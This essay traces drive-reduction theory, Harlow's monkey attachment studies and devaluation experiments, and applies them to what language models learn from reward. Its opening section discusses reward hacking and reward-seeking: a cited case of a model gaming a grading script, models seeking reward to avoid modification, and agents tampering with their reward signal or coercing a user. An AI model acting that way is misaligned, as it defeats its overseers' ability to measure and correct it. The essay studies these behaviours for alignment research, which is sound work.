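# What the collapse of drive-reduction theory suggests about values learned from reward

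## What it means to value reward

Drive-reduction theory, a leading account of learning in mid-twentieth-century psychology, held that an event strengthens behaviour only by relieving a need such as hunger. Many psychologists concluded from it that an infant comes to love its mother because she feeds it. But in the late 1950s, the psychologist Harry Harlow found that infant monkeys clung to a cloth figure that had never fed them. A related question has since come up in artificial intelligence, where developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, partly by scoring their answers and strengthening whatever scored well. A model trained this way might come to care about scores, or about something that merely went along with high scores, or it might pick up habits with no aim behind them.

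Psychologists call an event a reinforcer if it makes the behaviour before it more likely in future. A food pellet that follows a lever press is a reinforcer if the rat presses more afterwards, whether or not the rat wants the pellet or has it in mind while pressing. The nearest thing in machine learning is the reward signal, the number that determines how much a training algorithm strengthens or weakens what a model just did. But the rat sees, smells and eats the pellet, while the model may never encounter the reward signal, which is a quantity in the training program.

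Training changes the model's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a language model, the policy is the network itself, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or the whole answer. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, scores the answer.

### How reward acts on a language model

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a large part of all published text. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that this text includes clinical textbooks, questionnaires and first-person reports. It also includes much about exams, incentives and the training of AI systems, so a model can learn what a grader is before its own outputs are graded.

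In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model produces answers and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, according to how the answers scored. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, describe a common version in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and a verifier checks each answer or runs tests on it. The algorithm then updates the model based on the responses' relative rewards, so nobody has to supply a worked solution.

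Take a coding model as an example. It receives a request for a program that sorts a list of dates, and it writes one. A grader then runs ten tests that the model cannot see, and the reward is the share of them that the program passes. The simplest rule for turning that reward into learning is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

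Here *s* is the request, *a* is the program the model writes, π is the policy with weights θ, *R* is the reward and *J* is the average reward the model receives. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in which to nudge the weights to make that program more likely. The rule multiplies this direction by the reward and averages the result over the programs the model tends to write.

Suppose the model can write only two programs. It writes program A, which passes every test, 70% of the time, and program B, which passes none, the other 30%. If one adjustable number per program sets the odds in the standard way, the formula raises A's number by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and lowers B's by the same amount. When A's share reaches 99%, the change is only about 0.01. Versions that use relative rewards compare each program with the others written for the same request, so a program that passes six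 tests becomes less likely if the rest pass nine.

On longer tasks, rewards can arrive at several points. The algorithm then strengthens each action in proportion to its return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards discounted: *G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + … According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, standard practice with language models is to give a single reward at the end of the episode. Every word of the program then gets the same multiplier, including words in useless lines.

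In all these versions the reward is a multiplier outside the policy, and nothing in the mathematics requires it to appear in *s*, the text the model reads. The coding model reads a request and writes a program. The score goes to the training code, which changes the weights, and the next request doesn't mention it. *Physics of RL*, a post that builds a mathematical toy model of such training, describes the limiting case, in which a model could earn high reward by memorising a table of good actions for every training task, without representing the concept of reward. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued from the same fact in 2022 that we should not assume a trained model pursues reward.

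The gains from training with rewards can depend largely on the model itself. Mao and colleagues took two saved stages of the same open model, OLMo-2, and trained both on identical sets of answers to arithmetic problems, with rewards assigned at random. When the earlier stage had written the answers, it gained an average of 0.6 percentage points over 16 runs, while the later stage gained 4.5. In one run, the later stage rose from 13.5% to 80%. The average gains are modest, and results varied widely between runs. Still, random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so any real improvement must draw on what the model and the prompt already contain.

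A model can still work out that it has a grader, both from what it read in pretraining and from clues that the training environment may leave. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes a hand-picked transcript in which a model finds a grading script among its working files and adds irrelevant code because the script checks for it.

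### Four things the coding model might have learned

Suppose that after training, the coding model passes nearly all its hidden tests. It may value reward terminally, meaning that it wants a high score for its own sake and writes good programs as a way to get one. Such a model would submit an empty file if it learned of a bug that gave full marks for doing so.

A model with an instrumental concern for reward pursues the score because the score gets it something else. Højmark and colleagues mention avoiding modification and gaining future influence as possible aims. Such a model would exploit the same bug if doing so served its aim. Højmark and colleagues count both kinds of model as reward-seekers, meaning models that represent the grader or the reward and let their beliefs about it guide what they do.

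A model may instead care about the outcome that earned the reward. It wants the person who asked to end up with a program that sorts dates, and would want this even if there were no tests. But training does not single out one outcome, because working programs, passed tests and a high number in the log files all occurred together. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a similar coding agent and notes that even a model trying to raise the number in the log files would do well in training, as long as its best way of doing so was to pass tests. Højmark and colleagues cite a real case in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right through the level instead.

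The last candidate is a context-bound disposition, a learned tendency that is active in situations like those where training reinforced it and that makes no reference to reward. When a program handles dates, the coding model writes a check for leap years because programs with that check scored well in training. It can do this without representing the finished program in use, let alone a score. *The behavioral selection model* describes a robot that runs its grabbing routine whenever its rubbish detector fires near the centre of its view. Shard theory, an account of how training shapes values, calls such a tendency a shard.

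Højmark and colleagues suggest that a single model might follow rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders on tasks that look like its training, so they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs. Words like "want" and "concern" also imply less here than they might seem to. In *The behavioral selection model*, ascribing a motivation to a model means predicting what it will do from what it reads, without claiming that any part of the network is structured like a motive.

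A model that values "reward" could value any of several quantities. Redwood Research describes a model that seeks the number used to update its weights. That model would overwrite the number if it could, even if the tests failed and the logs showed a low score. Another model might care only about the return on its current action rather than the whole episode. When the only reward comes at the end of each episode, the return on each action equals the reward for the whole episode, so such training cannot favour a model that cares about one over a model that cares about the other.

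Cheating does not show which of these a model has. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that people often conflate reward hacking, which is scoring well by unintended means, with the motives behind it. A coding model that tailors a program to the likely tests might want the score, want something the score will bring, or be repeating a trick that was rewarded in the past.

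### Withdrawing the reward

Extinction, in which a lever stops delivering pellets and the rat gradually stops pressing it, is a poor guide to what the rat was after. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which pressing fell to almost nothing whether the rat had been pressing for the pellet or out of habit. Extinction also doesn't erase the original learning. The rat learns something closer to "pressing doesn't work here and now", and it presses again if the experimenter moves it to a different box, lets time pass, or gives it a few free pellets.

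For a language model, extinction may not happen at all. Once developers release a model with fixed weights, no update follows its answers, so the absence of reward makes no difference unless the model has some belief about it. If training continued with every reward at zero, the policy-gradient formula would multiply every update by zero and leave the weights unchanged. Real training runs often include other terms, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which could still change the weights. But a disposition to check for leap years would not fade just because it was no longer rewarded. A model with a terminal concern for reward, however, could change its behaviour immediately, without further training, if it learned that nobody was scoring its answers.

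### The devaluation test

A devaluation test uses that difference. The experimenter changes what an outcome is worth to an agent, or what the agent believes about the outcome, and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes without further training.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the animal version in the early 1980s. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then separately paired eating the pellets with illness until the rats rejected them. In the standard design, as Bouton describes it, a control group gets the same pellets and the same illness-inducing injection on different days and acquires no aversion. All the rats then get the lever back, but pressing it delivers nothing. If it delivered pellets, a rat could learn during the test that pressing now brought something unpleasant. Without them, a rat that presses less must be combining two things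 it learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings the pellet and that the pellet is bad.

After moderate training, the rats with the aversion pressed less. They had been pressing for something they expected and wanted, so the pellets had done more than stamp in a movement. After extended training, rats with the aversion kept pressing, even though they would have refused the pellet if offered it. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed action and the second habit.

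Whether a rat forms a habit depends on more than the amount of training. Bouton reports that rats with free access to a lever can form a habit in about 360 pairings of press and pellet, yet rats that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after roughly 1,054. The difference was due to predictability, because rats formed a habit when every tone brought at least one pellet but stayed goal-directed when only half the tones did, although the total number of pairings was the same. Habits also depended on place, since a rat that pressed from habit in one box became sensitive to the pellet's value again in another. The rat had therefore kept its older knowledge, and a devaluation result holds for the setting in which the experimenter obtained it.

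An agent can look indifferent to devaluation even when it isn't acting out of habit. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports what happens when the experimenter reduces the rats' hunger instead of making them ill. Rats that were no longer hungry pressed as much as hungry ones, unless they had already eaten the pellets while not hungry. Apparently they had to learn what a pellet was worth to them in that state.

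A similar problem has affected research on people. In several studies, participants earned snacks by pressing keys, ate one snack until they were full, and often kept pressing for it. Some researchers interpreted this as a habit formed after a single day's training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps for later. They ran a similar task with 107 students in which the devalued outcome cost money. Most students behaved in a goal-directed way, whether they had trained for one day or three, and the remaining habit-like responses were associated with weaker devaluation. Their reading seems right, and it suggests that telling a model its score no longer counts will devalue the score only if the model believes it.

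Schulz and Scheuber sketch how a devaluation test would run on a language-model agent. One copy of the agent gets brief training by reward and an identical copy gets long training. The experimenter then devalues the outcome, either by adding a phase in which it stops earning anything, without notice, or by telling the agent that it has lost its worth. The test gives no feedback, so the agent cannot learn from it.

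They also identify a problem that does not arise with rats. A language model has read about habits, incentives and people who stop trying when nobody is watching, so it can reproduce those patterns just by predicting text. They propose comparing the trained model with a "told copy", the same model without the reward training but with a written description of the training history. If the told copy behaves the same way, the result does not show that training by reward produced anything special.

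With those cautions, the four possibilities lead to different predictions in theory. The table gives the predictions for the coding model when only one possibility holds, assuming that the model believes what it learns and that the information changes nothing else.

| What the model has | The hidden tests reward a wrong sort order | Developers will delete this copy whatever it scores | Nobody will use the program, but the score still counts |
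|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal concern for reward | Writes the wrong order | No change | No change |
| Instrumental concern for reward, as a way to stay in use | Writes the wrong order while a high score still helps | Stops working for the score | No change |
| Concern for a program that serves its user | Writes the right order and loses marks | No change | Stops taking trouble |
| Context-bound disposition | No change | No change | No change |

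The bottom row is the least reliable, because a sentence such as "nobody will use this program" is part of the context and could trigger a different disposition even in a model that has no concern for outcomes.

### Planning, and where the reward process stands

*Predictive representations* (2024) recounts how reinforcement learning researchers formalised the difference between the two kinds of rat. They treated goal-directed control as model-based, meaning that the agent works out what its actions will lead to, and habit as model-free, meaning that it relies on stored values for the actions themselves. A third kind of agent could store a record of which situations tend to follow which, and look up their current worth when needed. If two end points swap their payoffs of $10 and $1 while the routes to them stay the same, this agent adjusts just as a planner would. Passing a devaluation test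 therefore shows that an agent is sensitive to outcomes, but not that it plans fully.

Whether an agent plans is also separate from whether it sees its reward process as something it can act on. *Physics of RL* contrasts taking actions that lead to high reward with thinking about the grading process and optimising for that. A commenter on the post objected that this conflates two distinctions and that all four combinations are possible, giving the example of an agent whose reward is a function of a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

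If the agent plans and treats the reward process as part of the world, it may scheme to seize control of its own reward signal. If it plans but treats the process as fixed, it leaves the signal alone and schemes to raise the measurements, such as the user's step count. In a deliberately extreme example, it forces the user to exercise endlessly. An agent without foresight can learn either behavior through reinforcement. It might tamper with its reward by accident, be reinforced for it, and tamper more until it does so reliably. Or it might threaten the user by accident and keep doing it because threats raise the step count.

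Tampering without foresight makes it hard to infer motives from behaviour. Training may gradually reinforce accidental edits until a coding model routinely changes its own test results. The model would look like a reward-seeker, but it would have only a context-bound disposition that happens to interfere with the grader, and it would go on editing after learning that the score was worthless.

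## Drive-reduction theory and the experiments that ended it

Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, wanted a theory of behaviour with numbered postulates, equations and predictions that experiments could contradict. His book *Principles of Behavior* (1943) made drive reduction the dominant theory of motivation in psychology through the 1940s and 1950s. Its central claim was that reinforcement always works by reducing a drive, such as hunger. The experiments that ended the theory were mostly simple. Animals learned and worked even though nobody could identify a drive that had been reduced.

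### Habit times drive

In Hull's theory, a need is a bodily lack, such as a lack of food or water. A need produces a drive, an unpleasant internal state that makes the animal active. A hungry rat in a box sniffs, climbs and scratches until it happens to press a lever that delivers food. The food reduces the drive, which strengthens the connection between what the rat was sensing and what it had just done. Hull called the strength of this connection habit strength. In his theory, the rat can learn to press the lever without expecting food or knowing what the lever is for.

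In the revised version that Hull (1949) set out in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, habit strength *H* grows with the number of reinforced trials *N*, quickly at first and then ever more slowly towards a ceiling of 1. The tendency to respond, *E*, is habit strength multiplied by drive, *D*:

$$H = 1-10^{-aN},\qquad E = D\times H$$

The constant *a* sets the speed of learning, and the animal responds only if *E* exceeds a threshold. Hull's full formula also includes factors for the intensity of the stimulus, the size of the reward and the delay before it arrives.

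Suppose that *a* is 0.03, the threshold is 2, and drive runs from 0 to 10. After 10 reinforced presses, a rat has a habit strength of about 0.5, and after 40, about 0.94. If the less practised rat is hungry, with a drive of 8, its tendency to press is 4, so it presses. If the more practised rat has just eaten and has a drive of 2, its tendency is about 1.9, so it doesn't press. Once its drive also reaches 8, its tendency rises to 7.5 without any further learning.

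In Hull's 1949 postulates, drive depends on how long an animal has gone without food, which an experimenter can control. It rises to a peak at about 59 hours, then falls as the animal weakens. Hull also treated drives as partly interchangeable, so thirst could set off some habits that the animal had learned when hungry.

### From milk to love

Much of what people do relieves no obvious bodily need, so Hull had to explain how they acquire new drives and reinforcers. He proposed that a neutral stimulus becomes a reinforcer if it regularly accompanies reinforcement, and that it comes to produce a drive of its own if it regularly accompanies a drive that then drops sharply. Neal Miller, also at Yale, demonstrated a learned drive of this sort in 1948. He shocked rats in a white compartment, then switched the shock off. The rats still learned to turn a wheel that let them out, because escape relieved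 the fear they had learned.

In *Personality and Psychotherapy* (1950), Miller and John Dollard explained personality as a collection of habits, using four elements that EBSCO's *Neal E. Miller and John Dollard's S-R theory* lists as drive, cue, response and reinforcement. Applied to an infant and its mother, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Hunger, thirst or pain produces a drive that the infant cannot relieve alone.
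2. The mother comes and feeds or soothes the infant, and the drive falls.
3. Her face, voice and smell accompany that fall day after day, so they become reinforcers.
4. Her absence often accompanies mounting hunger, so being without her comes to produce a drive too.
5. The infant repeats whatever brings her near, even after a full meal, because her arrival relieves the learned drive.

This secondary-drive account of attachment, also called the cupboard-love theory, predicts that infants will prefer whoever feeds them and that the preference will fade if the feeding stops. In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) described it as the common view among psychologists and sociologists. He objected that stimuli which gain their power from food lose it fairly quickly in the laboratory once the food stops, whereas affection for a mother can last a lifetime. His objection was reasonable but not decisive,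 because mothers feed and soothe irregularly, and according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, a digest from a textbook on learning, behaviour resists extinction longer when it is reinforced only some of the time.

### Reinforcers that relieve nothing

Saccharin tastes sweet, has no calories and passes through the body unchanged. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby offered it to hungry rats. The rats preferred it to water, and they learned which arm of a T-shaped maze led to it. The drink did not reduce their need for food, yet it reinforced the turn that led to it. This contradicts Hull's premise that an event reinforces behavior only by reducing a need.

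Hull's followers could answer that sweetness had accompanied nourishment ever since the rats first sucked milk, which would make it a secondary reinforcer. But then sweetness should have lost its power to reinforce as the rats kept tasting saccharin and getting no nourishment from it. In a later experiment, rats that received saccharin on 165 successive days showed no decline in their preference for it.

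Another possible defense of the theory was that reinforcement comes from a fall in the sensations that go with a need, even if the need itself remains. A sweet taste, for example, might reinforce behavior by briefly dulling hunger pangs. Hull had wavered between the two versions in 1943, and his 1949 postulate refers to a drop in the nerve signals characteristic of a need. In 1951 Sheffield, Wulff and Backer challenged this version by letting male rats run to a female in heat and separating the pair before the male ejaculated. The males learned to run to her, although the encounters presumably left them more aroused than before.

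Electrical stimulation of the brain made the same difficulty much harder to avoid. James Olds recalls in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* that he gave a rat about half a second of current, through a wire in or near its hypothalamus, each time it wandered into one corner of an enclosure. The rat kept coming back. Olds could then steer it to any corner an independent observer chose. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their own brains. When Olds later mapped the effects of stimulating different points in the brain, rats pressed more than twice a second at the most effective ones. Stimulation was rewarding at between a quarter and a third of the points tested, and clearly aversive at only about one in twelve.

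Some colleagues suspected that the current merely excited the rats, so that a large animal in a small box kept hitting a large lever. Others suggested that each pulse left something like an itch, which the next pulse relieved, so the rats would still have been reducing a drive. Olds therefore trained rats to run a maze for the current. They made fewer errors from trial to trial, which excitement alone would not explain. They also ran without errors on the first test of the morning, 24 hours after the last pulse, when any itch should have been gone.

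The current could also outweigh real needs. To reach the lever, rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet, and they took about four times as much shock as a hungry rat would normally accept for food. Other rats could eat for only 45 minutes a day, just enough to stay healthy. When they could also get brain stimulation in the same box, they almost stopped eating and would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in. This does not fit well with the idea that need governs behaviour, although a defender could still say that the current imitates relief somewhere inside the brain, and watching rats cannot rule that out.

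In 1953 Robert Butler put rhesus monkeys, one at a time, in a dimly lit box with two small doors, each carrying a card of a different colour. If the monkey pushed the door with the right colour, it opened and gave a 30-second view of the room outside. The monkeys learned which colour to push, and Harlow reports that they would open the door hour after hour with no reward but the view. In 1950 Harlow had found that monkeys would take apart a mechanical puzzle of pins, hooks and hasps without a food reward, and that they got better at it with practice.

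Both results count against the premise that motivation starts from a bodily lack. Butler's also conflicts with Hull's emphasis on reduction, since looking out of a dim box increases the stimulation that reaches the animal. Monkeys probably don't look around because looking has led to food in the past, since Harlow later saw the same persistent looking in a three-day-old monkey, which had had very little time to learn that link.

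### Learning before the reward arrives

Hull also assumed that no habit forms without reinforcement. Hugh Blodgett's 1929 experiments had already given reason to doubt this. Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze once a day, and some of them found no food at the end for the first several days. Those rats made many errors until the food appeared, and far fewer the day after.

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a larger version in 1930. One group of hungry rats found food in the goal box every day, another never did, and a third found it only from day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12 the third group performed as well as the group that had found food from the start. If reinforcement builds habits, the third group should have begun learning on day 11 and improved gradually, as the always-fed rats had. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the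 layout while wandering through the maze and used that knowledge once they had a reason to. Tolman called this latent learning, meaning learning that has not yet changed behaviour (Ormrod, 2008).

Reward still has an important role, since the rats did not hurry to the goal box until it contained food. But the result separates two functions that Hull had attributed to a single event, teaching the animal something and making it act on what it knows.

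### How the theory's defenders replied

Hull's 1949 equation already offered a partial answer. It includes an incentive factor, *K*, which rises with the amount of food the animal receives. Without the factors for stimulus intensity and delay, the equation is *E* = *D* × *K* × *H*. Suppose a rat builds up a habit strength (*H*) of 0.5 while wandering through the maze. With a drive (*D*) of 8 and an incentive (*K*) of 0.1, its tendency to run to the goal (*E*) is 0.4. When food appears, incentive jumps to 0.8 and the tendency to 3.2, an eightfold rise overnight with no change in habit.

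This accounts for the sudden improvement but doesn't explain where the habit strength of 0.5 came from if nothing had relieved the rat's hunger in the maze. Defenders could point to small reliefs, such as the experimenter lifting the rat out at the end of a run. Kenneth Spence, Hull's closest ally, kept the incentive factor but came to think that repetition could build such habits without any drive reduction. This solved the problem by giving up the premise that habits form only through drive reduction.

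The best evidence for drive reduction came from feeding animals without letting them taste the food. In 1952 Neal Miller and Marion Kessen fitted hungry rats with stomach tubes and delivered milk through them after a correct turn in a maze. The rats learned the turn, although rats that drank the milk learned faster. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, describes a related experiment by Garvin Holman from 1968, in which hungry rats drank a flavoured saccharin solution, then received food directly into the stomach, and came to prefer that flavour.

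Other results went the opposite way. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, discuss thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. When the experimenter switched off the green key and connected a yellow one, animals that received water in the mouth soon took up the yellow key, but those that received the same amount through a stomach tube never did. Yet water by either route helped to make them stop drinking. Relief of a need can evidently reinforce behaviour, at least for food, but it isn't always enough, and the results with saccharin and brain stimulation suggest it isn't necessary either.

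To explain curiosity, drive theorists seemed to need a different reply, which was to add a drive. On this account, monkeys that work to look out of a box have a curiosity drive, and the view reduces it. Harlow took this approach at first, in *Learning Motivated by a Manipulation Drive*, a 1950 report he wrote with Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer.

This reply works too easily. An experimenter can measure hunger as hours without food before seeing whether the rat presses the lever, so the claim that food reinforces by reducing hunger could turn out to be false. But if the only sign of a manipulation drive is that monkeys manipulate things, no result could disprove the claim that manipulation reinforces by reducing that drive. If theorists add a new drive for every new reinforcer, "reinforcement is drive reduction" becomes true whatever the animals do, and it no longer helps anyone predict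 what will reinforce behaviour. A curiosity drive could have been justified if, for example, hours in a dark box reliably increased it and an hour of looking out used it up. But the more such drives there are, and the less they have to do with bodily needs, the less remains of Hull's theory.

Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, think the charge of circularity can go too far, because a broad motive such as a need for competence can predict behaviour that nobody had in mind when proposing it. They object that naming the motive can seem to explain the behaviour without identifying the process that produces it. Hull's original drives were better in this respect because they had a source in the body.

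The theory lost its dominance gradually. As late as 1961, Brown's *The Motivation of Behavior* called Hull's multiplicative version "probably the most useful theory of motivation we possess", though Brown conceded it might be inadequate in places. Olds remarks that Miller, once the theory's chief proponent, still occasionally professed it years after the brain-stimulation experiments.

### What took its place

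Hull's account of what makes an event a reinforcer failed, as did his claim that animals learn nothing without one. Reinforcement itself was never in doubt. Olds's rats pressed a lever because doing so delivered current, and Butler's monkeys learned which colour to choose because choosing it opened a door. Psychologists went on using reinforcement to train animals and study learning, and most of what they knew about schedules, delays and extinction did not depend on drive reduction.

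The formula *E* = *D* × *H* also wrongly implies that a rat's pressing should drop as soon as its hunger does. The rats described earlier kept pressing when no longer hungry, unless they had already eaten the pellets while not hungry. Oxford University Press calls this incentive learning and counts it among the main reasons why the drive concept failed. Another is that animals often eat and drink before they run short, which seems to prevent a need from arising.

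Incentive theories hold that animals are motivated by the rewards they have learned to expect, and that hunger affects how much they value those rewards. This explains contrast effects. A rat that is used to large rewards and suddenly gets small ones may run more slowly than a rat that has only ever had small ones, although both are equally hungry and get the same food. It also explains why a signal for food can start an animal pressing a lever when it is already full.

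Later theories turned expectation into a rule for learning. The animal compares the reward it receives, *r*, with the reward it expected, *V*, and adjusts the expectation by a fraction α of the difference:

$$V \leftarrow V+\alpha\,(r-V)$$

If a rat expects nothing, gets food worth 1 and has an α of 0.5, its expectation rises to 0.5 after the first meal and 0.75 after the second. Once it fully expects the food, it learns nothing more from it, and its expectation falls if the food doesn't come. The difference *r* − *V* is the reward prediction error. Neurons that release dopamine fire in a burst when food arrives unexpectedly, long before digestion could have relieved any hunger.

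This rule takes *r* as given. It can describe learning from food, saccharin or a view through a door without explaining why any of them is rewarding, and this is the gap that Hull had tried to fill. Keramati and Gutkin bring back part of his answer. They describe the body's state as a set of quantities *xᵢ*, such as glucose level and temperature, each with an ideal value, or set point, *xᵢ*\*. Drive is the distance from the set points, and the reward from an outcome that changes the state by *k* is the resulting fall in drive:

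$$D(x)=\Big(\sum_i |x_i^*-x_i|^{n}\Big)^{1/m},\qquad r=D(x)-D(x+k)$$

The numbers *n* and *m* determine how steeply drive rises with distance from the set point. If *n* = 4, *m* = 2 and energy is the only need, drive is the square of that distance. An animal 5 units short of energy has a drive of 25. A meal worth 2 units cuts this to 9, so the reward is 16. The same meal has a reward of only 4 for an animal 2 units short, and −4 for one already at its set point, because it overshoots. If the first animal is also 5 units short of water, the reward from the meal falls from 16 to about 9, which fits evidence that one strong need can make things that satisfy another less attractive.

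Keramati and Gutkin, unlike Hull, feed this reward into a reinforcement learning algorithm that takes future rewards into account. They prove that if an animal discounts future rewards, the behaviour that collects the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps its body closest to the set points over time. This doesn't hold without discounting, because the reward lost by moving away from the set point equals the reward gained by returning later. The total reward then depends only on where the animal starts and ends, even if it nearly dies in between.

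Looking ahead lets the model account for behaviour that puzzled Hull's critics. In one experiment, animals received a cue each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop gradually disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Warming up moves a healthy body away from its set point, so simple drive reduction doesn't explain why they would do it. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns to warm up in advance because doing so reduces the total deviation from the set point over the following hours.

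In the model, the animal also estimates an outcome's effect on its body from taste and smell, so reward can arrive before digestion. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because its sweetness makes the animal overestimate what it will do for the body, and water through a stomach tube isn't rewarding because the animal senses nothing. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) found in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food* that sweetness without calories still produced a preference, but it reinforced behaviour much more weakly than sugar did, and responding for it did not grow over time. These results fit the model only partly, and nutrition evidently matters more than Sheffield and Roby's result alone would suggest.

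The revival has limits. Keramati and Gutkin explain overeating by giving especially tasty food a bonus reward that does not depend on need or a set point. They present their theory as fixing drive reduction's problems with anticipatory behaviour, learned rewards such as money, and food that bypasses the mouth. They do not list Butler's monkeys, and it is hard to name a bodily quantity that looking through a door would restore.

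## What attachment experiments found

It is hard to tell whether a human baby loves its mother for her milk, because the person who feeds the baby usually also holds it, warms it and talks to it. Newborns have too little control over their bodies for precise tests, and Harlow argued that by the time they have enough control, nobody can separate the influences that shaped them. Rhesus monkeys can be tested within about ten days of birth. Harlow therefore gave infant monkeys artificial mothers that separated milk from soft contact.

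The idea for Harlow's experiments came from watching laboratory monkeys that had been taken from their mothers within hours of birth and raised on bottles. They clung to the gauze diapers on their cage floors and threw tantrums when the staff took these away for washing. An infant on a bare wire floor barely survived its first five days. It did better with a wire cone to hold, and better still when the cone was covered in terry cloth. In an interview in Van der Horst's *John Bowlby and ethology* (2009), Harlow's student Stephen Suomi recalls that Harlow hated Hull's theory and says he probably designed the experiments mainly to refute it.

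### Milk from a wire figure

*Love in Infant Monkeys* (Harlow, 1959) describes eight newborn monkeys that each lived in a cage with two figures. One figure was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth. The other was bare wire mesh, which an infant could still hold on to while it drank. Four of the monkeys got all their milk from the cloth figure and four from the wire one. The two groups drank the same amount and gained weight at the same rate.

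If the secondary-drive account were right, each infant should have become attached to whichever figure fed it, and more attached the more it was fed. Only the behavior of the four infants that drank from the wire figure could test this, because the others got both milk and soft contact from the cloth figure.

All eight infants spent far more time on the cloth figure, and the preference lasted through 165 days of recording. They averaged about 18 hours a day on it, judging by Harlow's report that a later group averaged about nine hours, roughly half as much. The infants that drank from the wire figure stayed on it no longer than feeding required. As they got older, they responded to it less and to the cloth figure more, which is the opposite of what the secondary-drive account predicts.

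Time spent on an object is an imperfect measure of attachment, because an animal may just find the object comfortable to sleep on. Another group of Harlow's monkeys had both a cloth figure and a padded crib. They spent more time on the crib, probably because the figure was too steep to sleep on, but they clearly preferred the figure when they were in a frightening room. Tests that scared the monkeys are more informative about attachment than hours of contact.

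In the fear tests, Harlow put a frightening object into the cage, such as a mechanical teddy bear that marched forward beating a drum. The infants overwhelmingly ran to the cloth figure, whichever figure had fed them. In early tests, a terrified infant sometimes rushed blindly to the wire figure, but it soon left for the cloth one. After clinging to the cloth and rubbing against it for a while, the infant would turn to look at the bear, and sometimes climb down and approach it.

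In the open-field test, Harlow put an infant for three minutes in a strange room, six feet in each direction, with objects such as a doorknob and a crumpled piece of paper. He tested four of the eight infants twice a week for eight weeks, with the cloth figure present in every other session. When it was there, the infants clutched it, then began to explore, returning to it between objects. When it was missing, they often froze in a crouch or ran about screaming. Two observers scored crying, crouching, rocking and sucking. The 1958 paper reports that the cloth figure's presence halved the total score, and the 1959 article reports that its absence nearly tripled it. The wire figure helped no more than an empty room did, even for infants that had drunk from it every day.

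The secondary-drive account was most likely to hold for a different group of monkeys, which had lived from birth with only the wire figure. The figure had relieved their hunger thousands of times, and they had no cloth figure to prefer. According to Harlow, they showed no affection for it and got no comfort from it in the strange room. They ran to a wall or corner, clasped their heads and rocked, and their distress scores were the highest of any group. This is stronger evidence against the account than the choice between two figures, where a preference for cloth could have hidden a weaker attachment to the source of food.

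Harlow also adapted Butler's box, in which monkeys work for a view through a window. At 40 to 50 days old, four infants raised with both figures worked as hard to see the cloth figure as to see another monkey. They worked no harder to see the wire figure than to see an empty box, and again it made no difference which figure had fed them.

The attachment also lasted. Harlow separated the first four infants from the figures when the infants were about five and a half months old and tested them over the next six months. In the open field, they rushed to the cloth figure and now hardly left it, even to play. When Harlow put it under a clear plastic box, they were upset at first but soon settled down and brought objects to the box, so they drew some comfort from seeing the figure without touching it. They also worked harder at a three-part mechanical lock when the figure was behind the door. The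 1959 article reports little or no loss of responsiveness even 18 months after separation.

Harlow took this persistence as further evidence against a drive derived from hunger, because such a drive should have faded. However, most of the tests let the monkeys touch the cloth again, and Harlow acknowledged that this occasional contact might have maintained the bond. By 1959 he also thought that food probably made the infants' attachment appear sooner and made it stronger at first.

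### What the figures left out

Four monkeys is a very small sample. If each infant were equally likely to prefer either figure, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four that drank from the wire figure would prefer the cloth one. The case rests on the agreement between different tests and on later experiments in which infants also clung to cloth figures for most of the day.

The figures also differed in more than softness. The cloth one had padding, and both had heads with faces, which William Mason, a researcher in Harlow's laboratory, had advised against. Suomi recalls that Mason wanted a plain test of food against touch, thought a face would make the results harder to interpret, and left the project when Harlow insisted. The infants responded differently to a cloth figure and to a sloping board covered in the same cloth, which suggested to Harlow that clinging has an appeal of its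 own. They also preferred a rocking figure to a still one. "Contact comfort", Harlow's name for the deciding factor, therefore covers texture, grip and perhaps more.

The evidence on warmth is less clear. The 1958 paper describes both figures as heated, while the 1959 article says that infants left a heating pad for an unheated cloth figure. Harlow found that heating a figure did not seem to make it more attractive, but warned that the laboratory was always warm. In later experiments by Harlow and colleagues, infants given a choice between a warm figure and a cold one always chose the warm one.

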